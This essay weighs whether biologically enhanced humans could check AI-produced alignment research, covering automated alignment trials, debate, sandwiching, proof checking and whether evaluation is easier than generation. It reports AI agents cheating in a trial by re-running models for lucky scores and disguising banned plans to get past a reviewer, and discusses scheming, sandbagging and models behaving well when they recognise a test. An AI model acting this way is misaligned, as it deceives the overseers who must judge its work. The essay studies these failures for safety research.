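# Enhanced humans as verifiers of AI-produced alignment research

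## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. Researchers train models to resist misuse, look for signs of deception, and try to work out whether methods that work on today's systems will still work on stronger ones. AI systems now do some of this work. When they do most of it, it is called automated alignment research, and someone has to decide how far to rely on the results. One proposal for improving those decisions is to raise the intelligence of the people who make them by biological means, such as embryo selection or gene editing.

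Suppose a laboratory wants to train its next model with a new method and asks an AI system whether the method is safe. The system returns a 60-page argument that it is. The argument has three parts: experiments on small models, theoretical reasons why the results should hold for a model many times larger, and an estimate of the remaining risk based on both. A staff member, the evaluator, must decide whether the laboratory should rely on this argument. The evaluator can rerun the experiments but cannot test whether the theory holds for the larger model, because that model does not exist yet. Rejecting a sound argument would waste time and money, while a false acceptance, which is the approval of an argument that contains a serious error, would lead the laboratory to build the model.

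The argument could be wrong even if the AI research agents are not trying to sabotage anything, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues. Alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Work on these tasks will contain errors that nobody notices. Even correct findings can add up to an overconfident verdict if someone combines them badly, so in the example above the last chapter could fail even if every earlier chapter was right.

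### Why laboratories want to automate the work

The main reason for automating alignment research is speed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic said more firmly that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

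In July 2023, OpenAI made automating alignment research an official plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. The team was given four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Existing training methods depend on human supervision, which OpenAI expected to become unreliable for such systems. It therefore proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first, and then to use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. To make sure the researcher was trustworthy, OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, to automate the search for problematic behaviour and internal workings, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its techniques caught them.

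OpenAI said in a footnote to the announcement that it would not count the problem as solved until its evidence and arguments had persuaded other researchers in machine learning and safety. So even a plan built around an automated researcher relied on people to make the final judgment.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised 20% to the team. But the approach survived, and in 2026 *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* described it as a leading proposal for the field, with AI agents doing a growing share of the research as they become more capable.

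Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing trials. In April 2026 it gave copies of its model Claude a problem in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The challenge is to get the student to perform near its full ability despite the teacher's mistakes. This is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers closed 23% of the gap between teacher and student in seven days, while nine copies of Claude closed 97% in five days for about $18,000.

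The August trial was closer to everyday safety work. Claude had to train other models out of ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's technical report, the best method Claude found improved safety scores without damaging the model's abilities, still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat ideas from experienced human researchers. It also did well under Petri, an automated tool that probes a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation.

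These are strong results, and in both trials an evaluator could use a score to tell whether Claude had succeeded. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and its technical report discusses only what frontier laboratories "may eventually" hand over. The trials are good evidence that AI systems can do measurable alignment research, but much weaker evidence about the 60-page argument, where no benchmark measures what the laboratory most wants to know.

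### Helping people judge what they could not judge alone

Researchers generally use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. (Anthropic uses the term more broadly, for the whole problem of aligning models that are smarter than people.) The simplest method is to give the evaluator an AI assistant that looks for mistakes.

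Debate is a more structured version. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge less capable than either of them, who then gives a verdict. The judge may be a person or, to save time and money, a weaker model. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to spot when a capable opponent has an incentive to attack it. For the 60-page argument, a laboratory would have a second AI system argue that the training method is unsafe, and the evaluator would hear both sides.

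To test whether the opponent helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer. If judges reach the truth more often after a debate than after a consultation, the opponent probably helps.

Experiments on AI oversight are hard to score, because nobody can tell whether the oversight worked without knowing whether the AI's answer is right. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task where the model knows more than the people supervising it but a group of experts can still supply the right answers. For instance, people with no medical training might use a model to answer clinical questions, and the experimenters would mark the results against doctors' answers. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. It cannot reproduce the case in which no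 experts know more than the model. The difference between an AI system's ability and that of whoever judges its work is called the capability gap, and how oversight changes as that gap grows is an important question.

### What enhancement would raise

The methods above try to make the judge's task easier. Enhancement would change the judge.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones such as vocabulary and spatial puzzles. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general intelligence, or *g*. IQ tests estimate *g* and report it as a position within the population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. A score of 130 is 2 SD above average, and about one person in 44 scores that high. The scale ranks people against each other and does not measure an amount of intelligence, so a person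 who scores 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person who scores 100. This matters when comparing people with an AI system, which belongs to no human population.

Domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised skill in a particular field, is separate from general intelligence. Intelligence may help a person acquire expertise, but nobody is born with it. A very intelligent newcomer to machine learning might well miss an error that an ordinary specialist spots at once.

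Proposals for raising intelligence biologically fall mostly into two groups, embryo selection and gene editing. In embryo selection, a clinic reads the DNA of several embryos produced by in vitro fertilisation, and the parents choose among them partly on the basis of a genetic prediction, which adds up the small effects of a great many variants. Gene editing would change the variants directly, usually in an embryo, though some authors have also discussed editing the brain cells of adults. An enhanced evaluator is an evaluator whose intelligence has been raised by methods like these. Anyone selected or edited as an embryo would need a couple of decades to grow up before starting work, and would then also need to acquire the domain expertise.

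### Who has proposed it, and for what job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have all argued that smarter humans could help with alignment. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s. Soares works there, and Benson-Tilsen used to. Their texts mostly describe a role for enhanced humans other than evaluating AI-produced research.

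Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to do the research. MIRI's 2024 strategy update states their position that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should pursue enhancement first and have smarter people "figure out alignment" afterwards. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat the wish to have AI do the "alignment homework" as a symptom of researchers feeling unequal to the problem. They reject the idea, partly because they see no way to check whether an AI-generated proposal is safe or effective. Their alternative to automation is enhancement, which would hand the problem to someone smarter who already shares basic human motives.

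Judgement is still central to what they hope for, specifically researchers' ability to detect their own errors. They complain that present-day researchers' belief in a solution is a poor sign that it works. They compare this to alchemy, whose practitioners were reliably fooled about whether they could make gold. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page from If Anyone Builds It, adds that such researchers could recognise their own blind spots.

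Soares comes closest to the checking problem in a 2023 essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. One of the three obstacles is that real solutions are hard to tell from fake ones. He imagines officials who must decide which AI projects may proceed. One team reports how rarely its model says bad words, and another has tests showing that its model cannot deceive people yet. He expects the officials to fail. He concludes that the world should take another route altogether, such as uploading (running a human mind as software), rather than look for better judges. The MIRI update mentions cognitive enhancement as another such option, and counts it as an advantage that success would be clearer and officials would largely not have to judge.

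Benson-Tilsen, who now works on human intelligence amplification, also wants enhanced people to do research. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that he spent seven years working on AI alignment at MIRI and decided that no one alive, himself included, was smart enough to solve it. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of producing many people 7 SD above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion, and lists taste and judgement among the abilities he would like to increase. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that humanity must get safe AI right on the first try, so it needs good ideas more than trial and error, and good ideas need brainpower. He also expects that AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were.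 The essay does not discuss checking research done by AI, but he comes close to the subject in the Genetic Literacy Project article, where he says that "if it's smarter than you, you cannot tell what's dangerous necessarily".

The enhanced evaluator is therefore an adaptation of Yudkowsky and Soares's idea. They hope enhanced people will be able to tell a real solution from an apparent one, and the proposal applies that ability to work produced by an AI system. Finding the flaw in a 60-page argument may be easier than writing a sound one, though Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute how much easier. But the AI that wrote the argument may be far more capable than the evaluator, who would also have to keep up with a laboratory's schedule. Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that enhancement cannot work as a plan alongside continued AI development. They want the race to superintelligence to stop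 first, and the enhanced researchers then to have years or decades. Their support for enhancement does not extend to this use of it, which needs its own justification.

The case for enhanced evaluators depends on five assumptions. Each can hold partially, or only for some kinds of research, and a serious failure in any one of them would remove most of the reason for wanting such evaluators.

1. Somebody must check AI-produced alignment research before anyone relies on it.
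2. The checking rests in the end on human judgement.
3. More intelligent people check better.
4. Biological enhancement can deliver a useful gain in intelligence in time.
5. That gain widens the range of AI work that people can trust.

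## Whether human checking limits what AI research can be trusted

The 60-page argument is sound or unsound before anyone reads it, so it is not literally true that AI-produced research is only as good as its evaluators, though that is a short way to put the first two assumptions. Evaluators affect whether the laboratory has good reason to rely on the argument. A laboratory that relied on an argument nobody there could assess might get a safe model by luck, but it would have had no better grounds for expecting one than if the argument had been wrong.

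The claim to test is that people can rely on AI research only as far as they can tell good work from bad. Work that nobody has checked can still suggest experiments or point to a danger that people then confirm for themselves, but it cannot be a laboratory's reason for thinking a new training method is safe.

### Why people might be unable to grade the work

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, includes several reasons to doubt that people could check the output of a system smarter than they are. Such a system considers options that people would not think of, and its plans rely on facts that people do not know, so people cannot tell where a plan leads by reading it. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that field, and that they cannot check a plan that goes beyond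 what they could have devised. He has in mind plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The argument is weaker for research papers, because a reader can sometimes follow a proof that they could never have found.

His point about human graders applies more directly. People who rate AI outputs make systematic, predictable errors, so a system trained to earn high ratings learns what raters approve of, including what they approve by mistake. If evaluators are too easily impressed by long arguments with many experiments, the system will learn to write those. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal by Leike, similarly argues that in automated alignment research, rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

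Yudkowsky adds that the field of AI safety has no reliable way to recognise progress. He does not think that hiring geniuses from other fields would fix this, because people who made their names in fields where results are quickly proved right or wrong would be unable to tell good alignment work from bad. His view weighs against relying on intelligence alone to fix the problem.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI is much smarter than its users. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks a laboratory that asked an AI to solve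 alignment would, like the client, not know what it needed or which of its requests made sense, and that making the AI more capable or less deceptive would do little to fix this.

A client who cannot tell experts from confident impostors will hire the wrong person, much as someone training an AI may reward the wrong behaviour. If the client also fails to notice that the result is wrong, trying again does not help, because they see nothing to fix. Wentworth's remedy is for the client to become more of an expert. He expects even partial understanding to help, because someone who has thought about more of the ways alignment can fail is more likely to notice one of them. This suggests that even modest improvements to evaluators would be useful. But he wants the client to understand how to align systems much smarter than people, and a high IQ does not provide that knowledge.

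In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Josh Clymer summarizes a worry he finds in both Yudkowsky and Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people who don't know how to do the research train an AI to do it, the AI will repeat their mistakes and produce "slop". One of Clymer's readers pointed out that slop has subtle faults and is hard to tell from good work, like code from a language model that takes longer to check and fix than to write from scratch.

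### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

Leike and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano think this view underrates evaluators. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike bases much of his case for OpenAI's plan on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If he is right, AI systems can produce the research while people spend their time judging it.

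His examples are mostly familiar. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. A formal example from computer science is NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that for many of these problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking it.

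Peer review is the example closest to alignment research. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in all. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which he considers very high for about a hundredth of the effort. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also does not establish accuracy, since committees agree when they both accept the same flawed paper. The experiment suggests that reviewers pick up something real about a paper, but it does not show that they would find a serious error in one.

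In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano states the principle more strongly, writing that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He presents this as practical experience and does not argue for it at length. He also concedes that alignment may be unusual. People normally settle hard technical disputes by seeing what works, but he expects some of the highest-level questions about alignment to depend much more on careful reasoning.

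In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that the formal example is close to circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than generating. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A reader of the post added that a computer can easily multiply two large primes, while confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it, which is very hard.

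Christiano answered in the comments that nobody has to accept such work. An evaluator who asks for a program that stops, and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, the evaluator can ask whoever multiplied the two primes to provide them along with the product. A laboratory would not need to be able to assess every argument if its AI systems could produce arguments it can assess and it rejected the rest.

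The two then disagreed about how thorough a check has to be. Christiano observed that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that these checks are easy because nobody expects them to catch everything. He argued that if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano answered that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write one either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough to delegate tasks to AI.

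Christiano and Wentworth's disagreement is clearest in software security. Both accept that confirming an arbitrary program has no security holes is harder than writing a secure program. But checking a reported hole is usually easy, and Christiano expects AI systems to find the holes. As a counterexample, he asked for a real hole that people struggle to confirm even when someone points it out. Wentworth answered that he would not expect to notice such cases even if they were common, because a flaw that people cannot recognise is also hard to recognise as an example. Christiano replied that he had looked at entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another reader asked what happens when the AI stops reporting holes, since the evaluator will have confirmed many holes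 by then but still won't know whether any remain.

An evaluator may well be able to confirm a specific objection to the 60-page argument, so people have more reason to trust an AI system that reports a flaw than one that reports finding none. To rely on the argument, though, the laboratory needs to know that no serious objection exists, and the everyday examples offer little evidence of that. Leike acknowledges that shoppers cannot test nutritional supplements without expensive equipment, and that the market is often full of poor ones. He also allows that a reviewer who is afraid to run suspicious code might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw. He thinks his evidence strongly supports the principle for alignment research, but says it does not prove it.

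Checking alignment research could take a hundredth of the effort of producing it and still be too hard for the people who have to do it. Leike claims that evaluators with AI assistance have an advantage over AI systems about as smart as the evaluators, but a much smarter system could eliminate that advantage.

Leike has a good reply to the claim that evaluation is hopeless. If judging alignment research were as hard as producing it, human research would have the same problem, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. I assume few of his critics think every result is that hard to judge.

 

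### Judging the system as well as its work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent, because he could have invented it.

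How far an evaluator's approval can be trusted can depend heavily on the process that produced the research. Suppose an evaluator approves every sound piece of research and 5% of the unsound pieces. If 90% of an AI system's submissions are sound, 99.4% of the approved work will be sound. If only 1% are sound, the same evaluator's figure falls to about 17%. To get back to 99.4% by better checking alone, the evaluator would have to cut false acceptances from one unsound piece in 20 to about one in 18,000. If developers train the system on the evaluator's verdicts, the 5% may also rise as the system learns what the evaluator approves.

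Carlsmith's immediate goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research as well as the best human experts. People already judge one another's work at that level, so direct evaluation should be nearly enough. But he sees two complications. Researchers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good work, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI. They also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgment should count.

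How strict the checking must be depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI with no hidden aim may still appeal to its evaluators' biases, cheat to get a good grade, or produce work that they have no idea how to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches innocent bugs may miss bugs that the employee planted, so the employer also needs evidence about the employee's intentions. Peer review's good record in physics or biology is only limited reassurance against scheming, because reviewers in those fields have not faced much deliberate sabotage.

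A scheming AI could also deliberately hold back its best work, which is known as sandbagging. Even an evaluator who judged every submission perfectly might never learn what the AI had withheld. Enhanced evaluators could therefore help catch bad research, but they could not do much about sandbagging.

In 2025, Carlsmith thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming. If later models did scheme, he would want developers to detect and prevent it. He finds getting research out of a scheming model frightening, and thinks developers should do it only briefly, if at all. It would depend on very strong evaluation of the outputs, so better evaluators would matter most in that case.

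He is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof, and suggests automating it first and using it to improve the evaluation of other research. For example, AI researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of assistance help people find them. But he doubts that assistance can make up for every gap in ability. A giant team of average online workers would struggle to assess new work in string theory even if AI systems debated it for them, and string theorists might struggle just as much to assess superhuman string theory.

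In his essay, Carlsmith treats enhanced people as a fallback in case expert-level AI cannot be built safely or is not enough to solve the problem. They would do the research themselves, and he likes that they might have human values by default. But he thinks it unwise to count on them, partly because biological methods are slow.

### Whether other grounds for trust still need a human verdict

A laboratory that cannot follow an AI system's work can still examine the system's track record, training and internal workings. If any of these could justify trust without human judgement, the second assumption would be false.

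A track record is the closest substitute for checking an AI's research directly. Clymer suggests withholding everything after 2020 from a model's training data, then testing whether it can forecast later events or discover key results that researchers have since reached. The answers are already known, so grading the model takes no unusual insight. A system that did better than any human forecaster and reproduced several years of discoveries would have a stronger record than most experts.

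A laboratory wants to know whether a method that works on small models will work on future ones, so somebody has to judge whether success on questions with known answers carries over. Carlsmith describes a way to study this. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two, which gives them some evidence about level three. The evidence is much weaker if the AI can tell which problems people can grade. One of Clymer's readers thought developers could prevent this only by keeping a great deal of knowledge from the AI, which might severely limit its ability to do research.

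Clymer's main proposal is to train AI systems by having graders score how they approach a question, including how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Developers would choose questions on which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Several of these systems would then research and debate a decision, such as whether to deploy a new model, and give a joint answer. Clymer thinks the developer should defer to that answer if it is better than the one people would otherwise have reached, even if it is imperfect.

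That is a sensible standard, and it is less demanding for graders, who may recognise good research habits more easily than the right answer to an unsolved problem. But their judgement still shapes the system. Clymer also says the proposal depends on the systems being roughly honest at first and staying honest as their work gets harder, which he leaves to further research. A reader objected that systems trained to look honest will look honest whether or not they are.

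Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might settle whether it is honest. Carlsmith notes that if developers could see what an AI was trying to do, they could have strong evidence that it was doing its best even when they could not evaluate the result. Yudkowsky warns that training a model against such a tool partly teaches it to have bad thoughts the tool cannot detect.

Someone also has to understand what the tool has found. Wentworth imagines a person asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. A colleague inspects the model and correctly finds that it is not trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss decides that the answer must be trustworthy, although it had nothing to do with whether the plan was any good. An AI that was sincerely trying to answer could also be mistaken, so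 even a perfect lie detector would not show that the 60-page argument was right.

All these routes still depend on human judgement, but people have to judge whether the evidence about a system justifies relying on work they cannot follow, rather than follow every step of every argument. They can make that decision once for many pieces of research, spend longer on it and invite outside critics to challenge it. People may therefore be justified in trusting AI research that goes well beyond what any evaluator understands, and to that extent the word "only" is too strong.

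Deciding whether to trust an AI researcher is still hard. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for an expert-level AI researcher would be partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. The evaluator faces the same sort of task in the last part of the 60-page argument. If another AI system did this task, people would need a reason to trust that system. An enhanced evaluator might therefore be more useful for deciding which systems deserve trust than for reading their output line by line.

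In many fields, people eventually learn from results when they have judged badly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay contrasts alignment with research on making AI more capable, where developers can ultimately measure success by revenue or by chip and electricity production, and can recover from a failure and try again. For alignment, the commenter sees no measure beyond human judgement, which may be faulty. The laboratory could test the 60-page argument by building the larger model, but it has to decide whether to trust the argument before then.

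## Which kinds of alignment research are hard to check

Mistakes are found sooner in some kinds of alignment research than in others. Evaluators have four main jobs, and a single paper can require all of them: replicating experiments, checking formal proofs, judging whether results support a conclusion, and assessing conceptual arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* contrasts fuzzy tasks with "crisp" ones, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. Some fuzzy tasks are also easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though few people could write down the criteria. Many fuzzy tasks in alignment research are much harder to judge.

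### Replicating an experiment

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method halves how often a model lies under pressure. An evaluator who has the code can retrain the model and count the lies. The report might be wrong because of a bug, a miscopied number, test questions that leaked into the training data, or a lucky run. Someone who checks for these errors could find any of them within days.

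Anthropic's August 2026 trial, in which Claude trained other models to avoid ten common failures, was mostly work of this kind. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the grading. The AI agents sent their trained models to a separate evaluation program and never saw the test questions. For each failure, one benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and a monitoring model rejected the method if the code did something materially different.

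A later scan found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had re-run the same model to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

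More intelligence would add little to checking a score by repeating the run. A lucky score tends to drop on the repeat, however clever the evaluator is. The evaluator mainly needs computing power, programming skill and patience.

A verifier's patience may matter most in checking the write-up. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had AI agents work on open research problems drawn from recent papers, with an AI judge auditing each submission. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that checks for overt cheating, such as hard-coded values, almost never flagged this work. Submissions failed because the paper did not match the code or because a reader could not trace its numbers to the program's output. A single AI judge made all these judgments, so the exact pattern is uncertain. But tracing numbers is more tedious than difficult, and *Beyond fabrication* also tests whether software can do it.

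### Checking a formal proof

A laboratory might ask an AI system to prove that a monitoring scheme will catch at least a given share of forbidden actions, whatever the monitored model does. If the AI system writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit, a computer can check that each step follows.

Mathematics is a good test of how far this helps, because AI systems produced many proofs in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. In a body of AI research where each result builds on earlier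 ones, a similarly simple mistake could invalidate many more papers.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

Some results are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. According to the conjecture, any such map that is reversible close to every point is reversible overall, so no two inputs give the same output. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample that turns three numbers into three numbers, which Tao (2026) writes out in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. A patient student could check it with two short calculations. The first confirms that a quantity called the Jacobian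 determinant equals −2 everywhere, which guarantees that the map is reversible close to every point. The second confirms that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. This is a very strong example for Leike of a result that is easier to check than to produce. However, the check does not explain why the map works, and Tao devotes most of his post to that question.

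### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that the code states what people meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass.

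A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake quickly, but longer statements are much harder to read. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Lean's main library lacked the necessary definitions.

A statement can also be correct but cover less than readers assume. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a less general corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

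The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It holds, roughly, that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the checked theorem does not cover that claim.

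Running a proof checker can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the company's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Money can solve this problem. Intelligence might help an evaluator notice a subtle error in a formal statement, but the evaluator mostly needs to know Lean and the relevant mathematics.

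### Results that their authors do not understand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly because authors may no longer understand their own papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why it is studied. The committee expects that many such authors could not explain their result well or say what to study next.

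Each STOC submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* makes the human authors responsible for what they submit. The committee was also worried about volume and limited each author to five papers. STOC still lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

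The rules suggest that human understanding has become scarce in a field where people can often confirm that a result is correct. They are weaker evidence about evaluators, because they test authors and a conference has its own reason to want speakers who can answer questions. Even if a laboratory were content with a correct theorem that nobody can explain, it would have to decide whether the theorem applies to the model it is about to train, and people who do not know why a theorem holds are badly placed to say when its conditions fail.

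### Why proof settles few alignment claims

AI's success in mathematics carries over only partly to alignment, because most alignment claims have no agreed formal statement. Even in mathematics, where people usually agree on what a theorem says, translating it into formal language can be difficult. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that they are right. Presumably a wrong definition would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

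In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI's role, but they warn that a poor attempt to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

To prove in Lean that a model will not deceive its users, someone would first have to define deception formally, then describe the model and every situation it might encounter. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of deception. A definition that was too narrow would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof would not be evidence that the definition was right.

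Formal proof can help verify parts of an alignment argument. For example, a theorem about a monitoring scheme might assume that the model can act only through channels that the monitor watches. Once Lean has checked the proof, the evaluator can skip its steps and check whether that assumption holds for the laboratory's computers. This is less work than checking the whole proof by hand, but it requires knowledge of the real system, and Lean cannot help with it.

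### Judging what an experiment shows

An experiment can replicate and still not support its conclusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the file name, it may behave well because the name reveals the test. Anyone who reran the code would get the same reassuring result. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

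Anthropic's August trial contains an example, which Chen and colleagues point out themselves. They report that Claude's best methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. They rejected any method after which a model did significantly worse on one of three ability benchmarks. But the benchmarks were small, so the test generally rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that their test rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. An evaluator who read only the summary would probably get too favourable an impression, even though every number in it was correct.

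Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between Claude and human researchers as direct, because the conditions differed. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while Claude's best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is.

Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is impressive and resembles what laboratories hope to do with automated alignment research. The score comes from an automated audit, so how much safer the model became depends on whether the audit covers the situations that matter, which rerunning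 it cannot show.

AI agents have had trouble drawing conclusions from their own experiments on more open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

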